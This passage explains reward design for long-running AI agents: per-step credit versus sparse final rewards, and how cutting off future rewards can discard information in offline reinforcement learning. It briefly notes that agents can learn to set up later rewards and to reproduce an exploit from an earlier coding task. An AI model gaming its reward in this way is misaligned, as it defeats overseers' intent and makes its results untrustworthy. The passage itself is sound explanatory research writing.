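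Developers can also keep long tasks and give feedback more often. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that training is moving from sparse final rewards towards credit for individual steps. More frequent feedback doesn't necessarily make training myopic. If a developer calculates each step's credit from the final result, the agent still has an incentive to set up later rewards. If an overseer assigns the credit but ordinary training passes it back to earlier steps, the agent can learn the kind of exploit seen in the coding task.

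Cutting off later rewards does not hurt performance when the agent can fully recover from any choice at the next step, as in the programming tasks of Chen and colleagues. In other tasks, it can remove information that no amount of data will replace. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples for agents that learn from recorded experience, in deterministic environments that the agent can fully observe. If two actions earn the same rewards within the horizon and differ only afterwards, an agent that counts only those rewards has no basis for choosing between them.
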